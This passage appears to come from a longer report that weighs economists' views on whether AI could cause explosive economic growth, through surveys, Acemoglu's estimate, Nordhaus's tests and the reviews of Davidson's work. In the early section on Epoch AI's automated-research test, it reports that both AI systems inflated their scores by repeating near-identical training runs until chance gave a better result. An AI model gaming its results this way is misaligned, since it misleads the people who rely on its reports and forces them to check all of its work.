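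Epoch AI tested whether AI systems could carry out a whole research project, from having an idea to showing that it works. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that it gave 3,000 hours of graphics chip time each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that neither had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after an adjustment for how much it slowed down training. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

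Both systems inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. People would therefore have to check all of their research, and checking could become a bottleneck. Newer systems that had probably seen the published method still didn't match its score, which suggests that they struggle to carry out ideas as well as to come up with them. This is only one test built around one method, and Owen and Bye stress that recent systems do far better than those of a year earlier. For now, the test supports Jones's doubt about open-ended research much more than any doubt about well-defined work.

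Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether the loop of AI improving AI already sustains itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI. Raising the index by one point takes about 15% more effective compute. They also assume that 15% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 15% more efficient. So if a system scoring one point higher makes research at least 15% more productive, that gain is enough to reach the next point, and progress can accelerate without more staff or chips.

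The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, a gain of 9% per index point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would be about 4% per point. At either rate, the feedback loop of AI improving AI is too weak to sustain itself.

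These are averages, however, and the effect seems to be growing. The average over 16 points doesn't rule out that productivity doubled over just the last four, in which case each of those four points would have corresponded to a 19% gain, above the threshold.

Economic feedback could make up some of the shortfall. At 9% a point, the software loop has about 60% of the strength it needs. If two thirds of research spending goes on computing, the extended formula in Cunningham and colleagues' paper implies that each point would also have to raise output by about 4% to supply the rest. Sixteen points would then have raised world output by about 80%, far more than it has actually risen. AI companies' revenue is a more promising source of feedback, since it has been growing about threefold a year and pays for chips whether or not GDP rises. But the companies depend heavily on investors, who could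 stop funding them.

Even a self-sustaining loop of AI improving AI might not make the economy grow explosively. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise output. AI might improve quickly in software and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, but slowly at messier work. They think narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, but Davidson's forecast of explosive growth requires the broad kind. When Epoch gave six AI systems real tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of an employee. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two systems with the highest scores on the capabilities index also failed.

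## What do economists at large forecast, and what do the data show so far?

Only a few economists reviewed Davidson's report, and several of them already worked on AI. For the wider profession's view, he used a 2018 survey in which Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus asked experts how fast output per person would grow until 2100. The average answer was 2.06% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points. Every expert thought it at least 90% likely that average growth would stay below 5%.

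Davidson gave three reasons to discount this. The experts rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, where 5 meant someone who had studied the subject without specialising in it. The survey showed them growth figures for the twentieth century, but nothing about the earlier acceleration or advanced AI. It also did not let them comment on outcomes they thought less than 10% likely.

A further problem is that the survey uses averages, so an expert could expect growth below 5% and still allow for an explosive decade. If output per person grew by 30% a year for one decade and by 2% a year for the other 80 years, average growth over the whole period would be 4.8%. But on a bell curve with the survey's mean and spread, an average of 4.8% or more has a probability of a little under 1%, so the survey still counts against Davidson's claim that explosive growth is at least 10% likely.

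### Asking economists to assume rapid AI progress

Open Philanthropy later funded a survey that asked about AI. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts who worked at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average.

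All participants first forecast the American economy based on their own expectations, then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Research that took years takes months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenario describes only what AI can do, so participants had to judge how quickly firms would use it. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance.

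| Median forecast of yearly GDP growth | Own expectation, 2025–2029 | Own expectation, 2045–2049 | Rapid progress, 2025–2029 | Rapid progress, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The economists' 2.5% growth forecast is slightly more optimistic than those of most official forecasters, who expect about 2% for the next few years. Even with rapid AI progress, the economists' median forecast is close to the growth rate of the post-war boom. The median economist gave a 10% chance of growth above 7% in the late 2040s, and the median AI expert a 10% chance of growth above 9.3%. Karger and colleagues cite Davidson's 30% growth figure and note that no group's forecast came close to it.

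The economists' most common explanation was that new technology spreads slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to affect productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

But the size of the gain they expect is hard to reconcile with the scenario. Their forecasts imply that American GDP in 2050 would be $54.7 trillion with rapid progress and $43.7 trillion otherwise, a gain of 25%. Under the production formula used for GATE, with Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, AI could produce that gain by fully automating about 14% of tasks. The true share would be somewhat higher, because the lower GDP figure already includes some AI and because the economists expect fewer people to work if progress is rapid. Even so, in the scenario AI would by then have been better than people at most tasks for twenty years. The forecast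 makes sense only if firms leave most of that ability unused, or if the tasks AI can't do limit output even more than Jones and Tonetti assume.

The survey has other limits. Only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts completed it, and just two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known ones. It also displayed past growth figures prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards them. And AI that surpasses people at most tasks is a weaker assumption than Davidson's, since growth explodes in his models when machines can do everything.

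### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about what it would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in the economists' forecasts. For GDP growth up to 2030, about 80% of the variation came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about growth within a given AI scenario made up 16%, and disagreement about which scenario would happen made up 0.3%.

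This is good evidence about the economists who took part, but weaker evidence about the dispute between economists and AI companies. The calculation groups all rapid progress together, so someone who expects AI slightly better than people counts the same as someone who expects superintelligence. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may miss the people in the industry with the most extreme expectations.

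Anthropic's later survey, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), found that 91% of the company's staff and 39% of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. But in both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect more unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. That fits Cunningham's view, although the survey asked about unemployment and didn't sample economists as a group.

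Economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas agree with technologists that an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening, but they reject the technologists' growth forecasts. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they accept that such an explosion can lead to explosive growth in a textbook growth model. Yet they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years, and 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline.

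They suggest considering how rich a country will be before considering its growth rate. Most people would call it a great success if America became twice as rich in 15 years, which takes growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make it ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

In their view, double-digit growth needs five things at once. Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy, people have to keep spending heavily on what machines make, and AI has to speed up research enormously. The extra output also needs buyers and firms willing to invest in producing it, and AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of its value. In the earlier town example, faster research mainly affected how soon growth passed 10%. Without it, growth still reached that level, but only after more than twenty years, too late for the period Moll and Imas discuss.

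Moll has bet on this view. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and a partner staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. MacAskill's side wins if American GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033, measured from its previous peak so that a recovery from a recession doesn't count. Both sides would break even on average if the chance of such growth were 20%. MacAskill's side presumably thinks the chance is higher, since winnings are worth less to people who have just become much richer, and Moll's side thinks it is lower.

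None of this directly contradicts Davidson's claim, which covers the whole century. Moll and Imas say they aren't arguing about 2080 or 2100. They disagree with people in AI companies, such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has suggested growth of 10–15% a year.

Some growth economists have described how growth that fast could come soon. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Anthropic Institute, includes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP then grows by 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed American adults, and the median respondent's answers fit a middle scenario, in which AI raises GDP by 8% by 2030.

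### What shorter polls add

Most other polls ask vaguer questions. In 2025 the Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked its panels of leading economists whether AI would substantially raise the growth of income per person in the United States and Western Europe over ten years. The Kent Clark Center's *AI and Growth* gives these answers, weighted by how confident each economist was:

| | American panel | European panel |
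|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 4% | 2% |
| Agree | 42% | 42% |
| Uncertain | 47% | 50% |
| Disagree | 8% | 6% |

The question didn't define "substantial". Olivier Blanchard, who agreed, put the likely gain in productivity growth at half a percentage point or more. By that standard, an economist could agree and still think explosive growth is absurd.

In October 2026 the *Financial Times* polled 94 economists in Asia, the United States and Europe, and 54% expected many or nearly all of the G20 economies to make significant gains in growth and productivity from AI over the next decade (冷眸, 2026, *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美*). In a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, about 80% of economists expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like it did in 2026, as did about 80% of AI experts, superforecasters and the public (Pethokoukis, 2026, *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed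 Economy*).

Few economists are dismissive. In July 2026, over 200 of them, along with 16 Nobel laureates, called for urgent action to understand AI's effects (Lichtenberg 2026, *'We are driving in the fog'*). The typical economist expects AI to help growth, but only modestly by historical standards, and by a tiny amount compared with the explosive growth Davidson models.

### How Acemoglu got less than 2%

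The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel prize in 2024. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, published that year, uses the standard result that a small fall in costs in one part of the economy raises total factor productivity (TFP) by that part's share of the economy multiplied by the cost saving.

1. AI could affect about 20% of tasks, measured by the wages people earn doing them.
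2. Firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI saves about 27% of the labour cost of a task. This is an average from two experiments, one with customer-service staff and one with people doing professional writing.
4. Labour makes up about 57% of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is 27% × 57%, or 15.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives a TFP gain of about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Firms would also buy more equipment as they became more productive. With that investment included, a simple growth model gives a GDP gain of about 0.7% / 57%, or 1.2%, and even Acemoglu's more generous versions give less than 2%.

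The formula itself is uncontroversial. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same one in 2024 and reached a very different answer. They got 0.5–1.3 percentage points a year, at least seven times as much, by assuming that AI could do more tasks and that firms would find more of them worth automating. The table changes Acemoglu's inputs one at a time and then together:

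| Assumption | Gain in TFP over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.7% |
| AI affects 60% of tasks instead of 20% | 2.1% |
| AI removes the whole labour cost of the tasks it takes over | 2.6% |
| Firms use AI for every task it affects | 3.1% |
| All three changes together | 34% |
| AI does every task in the economy for nothing | 57% |

The inputs reflect AI as it was in 2023, and some look low now. In the survey by Sacher and colleagues, 26% of American adults who use AI at work reported that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. Raising the labour saving from 27% to 75% would lift the ten-year gain to 2.0%. But the survey responses are people's own estimates, probably for tasks that suit AI well.

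The last row shows a limit of the method, because the formula gives growth of only 4.6% a year for ten years even if AI does everything at no cost. The formula holds for small changes, and it leaves out the cause of explosive growth in Davidson's models, where machines build more machines and do research that improves them. Acemoglu's calculation can therefore show that AI like today's won't cause explosive growth, but it can't show what would happen if machines did all the work. Potlogea and Ho compare his estimate with GATE's results as if they were estimates of the same thing, but Acemoglu holds fixed the tasks that AI can do, while in GATE AI takes over new tasks as computing power grows.

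Acemoglu mostly disputes the timing. He told the Clark Center that applications able to raise productivity substantially "aren't around yet" and that complex organisations take time to adopt new ones.

### Nordhaus's tests

Economists can also look for early signs of explosive growth. William Nordhaus, who co-wrote the 2018 survey, worked out what these would be in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He started from the rapid fall in the price of computing. This can cause explosive growth in the whole economy only if computing makes up a growing share of it, which requires an elasticity of substitution above 1.

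Consumer spending could drive explosive growth, but only if people spent a growing share of their income on digital goods as those goods got cheaper. Nordhaus found that goods whose prices fall quickly tend to make up a shrinking share of spending, and Vollrath and Ben Jones have argued the same.

The other way is through production, as firms replace workers with computers and software. Productivity and wages would then grow faster, owners of capital would receive a growing share of income, and computers and software would make up a growing share of the capital stock. Most of these signs were missing. The two shares were rising, but so slowly that, on those trends, an explosion was still roughly a century or more away.

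### What the tests would find now

There is still no sign of explosive growth in the productivity data. In the five years to 2025, American TFP grew by 0.97% a year and labour productivity by 1.94%. Productivity has picked up recently, but in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) attribute this mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and judge AI's effect on productivity so far to be small.

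Investment has changed a great deal. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle invested a total of $448 billion in 2025, about 1.5% of American GDP, though some of this was spent abroad or on things unrelated to AI. If this investment continues, computers will become a larger part of the capital stock, which is one of Nordhaus's signs.

There are two reasons not to read too much into it. Carollo and colleagues found that the boom has pushed up the prices of things data centres need, such as memory chips, whereas Nordhaus's explosion depends on computing getting cheaper. Building data centres also adds to GDP right away, whether or not customers later pay enough for their services to cover the cost. A better test is whether a growing share of income goes to computers, and on Jones and Tonetti's figures that share was falling until recently.

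Labour's share of American income has drifted down since about 2000, to 55.5% in 2025. In the model with land described earlier, growth started to accelerate once machines' share passed 75%, which would leave 25% for labour. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect labour's share to fall to 50% by 2050, or to 45% with rapid AI progress. If it kept falling at the same pace, it would reach 25% in the 2160s on the first forecast and around 2100 on the second. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, who measure labour's share differently, it drops from 60% to 45% by 2030, which would be easy to see in the data.

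The evidence on jobs and wages is mixed so far. One American study found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to others. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI. Wages in the most exposed American industries haven't fallen, and nobody has reported the rapid rise in wages that would meet Nordhaus's test.

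These figures don't rule out explosive growth later, because output could respond late to progress in AI. In Davidson's takeoff model, world output still grows at about 3% a year ten years before AI can do every task, and at 9% five years before. If that model is right, today's growth suggests that full automation is more than five years away, but it is almost no evidence about whether full automation is fifteen years away.

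Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago, another member of the Clark Center's panel, expects substantial productivity gains from AI but thinks the statistics will probably understate them at first and overstate them later. Firms spend money and staff time on reorganising around a new technology before they see the benefits, and statisticians count those costs without counting most of what the firms are building.

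## Did the analysts earn credibility among economists?

Growth figures can't yet show who is right, so the analysts' credibility depends on what economists thought of their arguments. In the published reviews of Davidson's 2021 report, economists praised his knowledge of the literature and mostly accepted what his models imply if machines can do all work. They disagreed mainly with the probabilities he drew from the models.

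### How the reviews came about

Davidson asked reviewers for comments on his drafts and answered them. Some replied to his answers, and Open Philanthropy published the exchange if the reviewer agreed. The reviewers could not reject his work, whereas at an academic journal an editor picks the referees, usually keeps their names from the author, and can reject the paper.

Korinek and Vollrath answered written questions from Davidson, who asked whether 30% growth by 2100 was the right thing to study, what he had left out and whether his reasoning was convincing. He also asked Vollrath how likely explosive growth would be if AI could replace people at every task. Korinek, whose questions were about an earlier draft, wasn't asked this. Ben Jones commented without set questions and chose not to give any probabilities.

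The reviews changed how Davidson presented his argument more than they changed his conclusions. He marked his revisions in the published copy of Korinek's review. One revision clarified the difference between models that explain technological progress and models that take it as given.

Vollrath complained that the report seemed to treat explosive growth as the default, which sceptics had to disprove. He compared this with extrapolating his daughter's weight, which tripled in her first year. At that rate she would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds at 18, but she weighed a little over 100. Biologists have decent theories of why children stop growing so fast, and Vollrath thought economists' theories were likewise a better guide than extrapolation. Davidson replied that he had meant to contrast 150 years of steady growth with 10,000 years of acceleration, and he edited his abstract.

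Davidson did not change his 25% chance of an unforeseen bottleneck, the number that his two most sceptical reviewers, Ben Jones and Vollrath, gave him most reason to revisit. Both reviewed the final version of his report, but a copy from June 2022, a year after publication, still has the same figure. He did include bottlenecks in his 2023 takeoff model.

### What four reviewers thought

| Reviewer | Davidson's grasp of the literature | The models, if AI can do all work | The odds of explosive growth |
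|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Jones | "Admirably clear" | Faster growth possible in theory, if more machines always mean more output | "Very unlikely", with no number |
| Korinek | Covers the most important themes | Worth taking seriously over periods that matter to humans | No number, but human GDP may stagnate |
| Vollrath | Some of the growth models are out of date | AI doing research is the best argument | About 0% for output and 20% for productivity |
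| Unsigned reviewer | No general verdict | Easy to produce in models like Chad Jones's | Above zero, at least for some time |

The praise for Davidson's reading is significant because some of it came from people who had written the literature. Ben Jones, who co-wrote the paper behind the bottleneck objection, said that Davidson had already dealt with the paper's arguments in depth. That was a considerable achievement for a newcomer to economics.

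Korinek said that he hadn't gone through the entire report in detail, so his approval applies more to its themes than to its calculations. Davidson had spent many pages criticising early growth models that need exact conditions, but Vollrath doubted that anyone still based their work on them. Vollrath also pointed him to older work by Robert Solow and Olivier de La Grandville on when machines can replace workers easily enough for an economy to keep growing just by adding more machines.

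On the models, even the most sceptical reviewer accepted an important mechanism. Vollrath reasoned that the number of human researchers might grow by 2% a year, while the supply of AI researchers could grow by 20%. Productivity growth should then be about ten times as fast, even if ideas keep getting harder to find. With the return on research of 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues estimated, the two rates would be

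2% × 0.32 = 0.64% a year

20% × 0.32 = 6.4% a year

This is a tenfold rise but far below explosive growth. By the same estimate, research effort would have to grow by 94% a year to raise productivity by 30%. A reviewer can therefore accept Davidson's mechanism and still reject his forecast.

Davidson had also tested his colleague Roodman's work before relying on it. Because Roodman's equation ignores how fast the economy has lately been growing, Davidson built a rough alternative that starts from the current growth rate. Each time the economy grows by a set factor, the model picks at random one of the changes in growth that followed similar expansions in the past, giving more weight to recent ones. It gives an even chance of explosive growth by 2093, compared with 2044 in Roodman's model, and a 15% chance that it never happens. Davidson said he didn't take the precise numbers seriously, but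 the exercise showed he was willing to weaken his own side's most striking result.

The odds are where Davidson and the economists parted. In his blog post, Davidson built his minimum of 10% from two parts, a chance of more than 30% that human-level AI arrives in time and a chance of more than a third that it then causes explosive growth. Economists had special knowledge only of the second part. Vollrath put it at 20% for productivity, and with Davidson's own best guess of 45% for the arrival of the AI, that gives

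45% × 20% = 9%

This is just under Davidson's minimum. For world output, which Davidson was forecasting, Vollrath's answer was about zero, whatever the chance of the AI arriving. Ben Jones is harder to place because he said "very unlikely", which means less than 10% on the scale climate scientists use, but he didn't say he was using that scale.

Davidson estimated the second part at 60%, but wrote that he would have said about 75% if he had chosen the figure directly. This suggests that he was intuitively more optimistic than his argument supported. He was also candid about the other side, calling the 2018 expert survey the most compelling evidence against explosive growth from the forecasters who expect growth to stay steady.

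### The dispute over how negative the reviews were

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk, later called published reviews of Davidson's work a "strong negative assessment". The critic had quoted Vollrath and Ben Jones. The critic had also quoted the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, who reviewed an earlier report in which Davidson estimated when human-level AI would arrive.

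Davidson replied that the quoted reviewers of the earlier report were criticizing its method. Some thought his numbers were too precise or wanted a range of probabilities instead of a single one, but that didn't mean they thought his estimate was too high. Halpern had also called the report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when such AI would arrive.

Davidson conceded that two reviewers gave much lower odds of explosive growth than he did. But he thought their reviews were more positive overall than the critic implied, and he quoted Ben Jones's praise for the report's balance and clarity. He said the reviews had helped him move from worrying that he had missed something big to knowing why some experts disagreed, and he believed he could now hold his own in that disagreement.

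Davidson was right that Ben Jones praised his work, and the critic was right that Jones thought 30% growth very unlikely. Davidson quoted the opening paragraph of Jones's review. Jones gives his view of the odds in the next paragraph and spends the rest of the review explaining it. Davidson also claimed a solid understanding of the considerations, which is hard to reconcile with his having done very little research on bottlenecks, the consideration Jones thought mattered most.

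The exchanges are better evidence of Davidson's standing than either side's description of them, because reviewers sometimes conceded points. Ben Jones had argued that 25 years of 30% growth would make people about 1,000 times richer, when all of history had made Americans only 100 times richer than the starvation level, so those 25 years would need ten times the progress of all human history. Davidson answered that much early progress had gone into feeding more people instead of making each person richer. Jones called this a fair point and said he might have overstated the comparison, but he did not change his mind about sustained growth at that rate.

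### Who was asked, and who agreed to publish

Open Philanthropy links only to reviews whose writers gave permission, so readers can't tell what the unpublished ones were like. It lists nine, six of them by academic economists. The other three are by Ben Garfinkel, who had criticised the ancient growth data; Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI; and Ege Erdil.

Of the seven academic economists whom Davidson thanks, only Chad Jones has no published review. He may have refused permission to publish his comments, or he may have sent only informal remarks. His review is a notable omission because Davidson's preferred explanation of modern growth comes from Jones's work.

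Asking permission to publish therefore left out little from the economists Davidson thanked, and it didn't screen out harsh verdicts. Vollrath, who gave the lowest odds, answered "Sure!" when Davidson asked to publish his review, and again when Davidson asked to name him. Some reviewers may still have been more polite because they knew others would read their comments.

The invitations probably had more effect. Davidson invited people who could judge growth theory, several of whom were already writing about AI. Economists who thought the question silly would have been less likely to spend a day on the report, as the unsigned reviewer did. The economists who reviewed it were therefore probably more open to its conclusion than the profession as a whole, which makes the doubts of Ben Jones and Vollrath more telling.

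Open Philanthropy doesn't state in its list of reviews whether it paid the reviewers. Payment can persuade busy people to read a long report by an unknown author, which would have widened the pool of reviewers beyond enthusiasts, but it can also make reviewers kinder to the organisation paying them. If Open Philanthropy did pay, this had little effect on at least one forecast, since Vollrath put the odds at zero.

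### What economists use the work for

Citations are unprompted evidence of whether economists find the analysts' work useful. The September 2025 version of Trammell and Korinek's survey lists about 85 works, nine of which have an author from Open Philanthropy, Epoch AI or Forethought.

Trammell and Korinek use the analysts' work mostly for facts about AI. Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy estimated in 2020 that a human brain does about 10^15 calculations a second, and Epoch AI's staff estimated how much computing power the world's Nvidia chips provide. From these two estimates, Trammell and Korinek calculate that the chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. That is about as many researchers as the world has now, and the number that the available chips could run has been doubling roughly every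 ten months.

Trammell and Korinek also rely on Eth and Davidson's review of progress in AI software, in which the data needed to train an AI system to a given ability halved about once a year. They suppose that AI needs roughly 10,000 times as much data as a person to learn a skill. Closing that gap would take about 13 halvings, so AI might learn as efficiently as people within one to two decades.

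They turn mainly to other economists for growth theory. They cite Davidson's 2021 report only once, in the conclusion, as one side of a debate about whether AI's power to speed up growth is a good guide to how dangerous it is. They also cite Roodman's paper once, to support the remark that population growth before modern times was arguably close to hyperbolic. They refer readers to a 2023 note by Trammell for a proof of the condition under which growth accelerates, and credit a more general version to Davidson's later paper with Halperin, Houlden and Korinek. They mention GATE among models that forecast nearly complete automation of research within several years, and warn that such models have "some speculative elements".

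The analysts' most useful contribution to Trammell and Korinek's survey was measuring AI, which few economists had done. The survey is weak evidence that the analysts' influence has spread, because Trammell and Korinek had both reviewed Davidson's report and Korinek had written a paper with him. Karger and colleagues also cite Davidson, but Open Philanthropy paid for their survey.

Coauthoring a paper is a stronger sign of respect than sending friendly comments, because the academic shares responsibility for the result. Korinek and Halperin have coauthored with Davidson, and Potlogea with Epoch's staff. But the analysts' work has rarely appeared in journals. Of the nine works on Trammell and Korinek's list, eight are reports, blog posts or working papers.

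Tamay Besiroglu published an article in *Research Policy* in 2024 with Nicholas Emery-Xu and Neil Thompson. Trammell and Korinek cite it for evidence that capital accounts for a large and growing share of the cost of AI research. Emery-Xu was one of Trammell and Korinek's research assistants. Golub had recommended publishing GATE after revisions, but in September 2025 Trammell and Korinek still listed it as a technical report.

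### A complaint about the method

Other economists thought the whole approach could not support a forecast. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, called Davidson's report and Erdil and Besiroglu's review useful as thought experiments but "limited methodologically" in the foundation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023).

His central complaint was that explosive growth follows trivially from assuming that AI can do all work. Erdil and Besiroglu had found that growth then accelerates if the inputs that an economy can accumulate account for more than 68% of production. That threshold is one minus the return on research:

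1 − 0.32 = 0.68

Hammond didn't think Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 0.32, which came from human research, would hold once AI researchers became abundant. He expected it to fall towards zero without a major technological breakthrough. He compared AI workers to migrant workers in Qatar, whose labour is so plentiful that one more worker adds little.

However, the return on research would have to fall a long way to change the conclusion. If land accounts for 5% of production and machines for the other 95%, growth accelerates as long as the return is above 0.05, which is less than a sixth of the estimate. Hammond gave reasons to expect a fall but did not estimate its size.

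He also doubted that increasing returns in one business add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria can reinvest its profits and make pizza ever more cheaply, but eventually people get tired of pizza and want hamburgers, and better ways to make pizza may not help anyone make hamburgers. He noted that economists still can't agree on how much of the gap between rich and poor countries comes from education and skills, because the answer depends heavily on which production formula they assume. If economists can't settle a question about existing economies with these formulas, he thought it unwise to trust them about an economy run by machines.

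Hammond preferred a theory from the economist Thomas Philippon, in which technology adds a roughly constant amount to productivity each year instead of a constant percentage. An economy with productivity of 100 that gains 2 points a year grows by 2% at first, but by only 1% once productivity reaches 200. Major inventions such as electricity raise the yearly gain. Hammond expected AI to raise it too, perhaps dramatically, before growth settled down again. He struggled to imagine growth ever staying at 30%.

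The complaint about method applies to economists as well. Aghion, Jones and Jones got accelerating growth from models of the same kind, and so did Trammell and Korinek. The complaint is strongest against Davidson's probabilities, because the economists showed only that growth would accelerate under certain assumptions, while he also estimated how likely that was. Hammond did expect AI to set off an "intelligence explosion" and thought his own growth expectations were in the same direction as Davidson's, though much lower.

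### Economists who stayed away

Far more economists have ignored the analysts' work, especially the 2023 takeoff model, than have criticised it. Their silence is hard to interpret, because some may never have heard of the reports and others may have thought them too speculative to answer.

The economists and researchers who did engage often had ties to the funder or to the analysts. Erdil, for example, reviewed Davidson's report, and the funder also supported a review he wrote with Besiroglu to build on Davidson's analysis. But funding didn't always lead to agreement, as Clancy's scepticism showed.

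Chad Jones has done as much as any leading growth theorist to talk to both economists and the analysts. When he lectured on AI and growth in a series on AI risk at Berkeley, hardly anyone in the audience had a doctorate in economics. During the questions, he pointed out that technologists had correctly predicted how AI would develop over the previous few years. He still expects the economic gains to come slowly.
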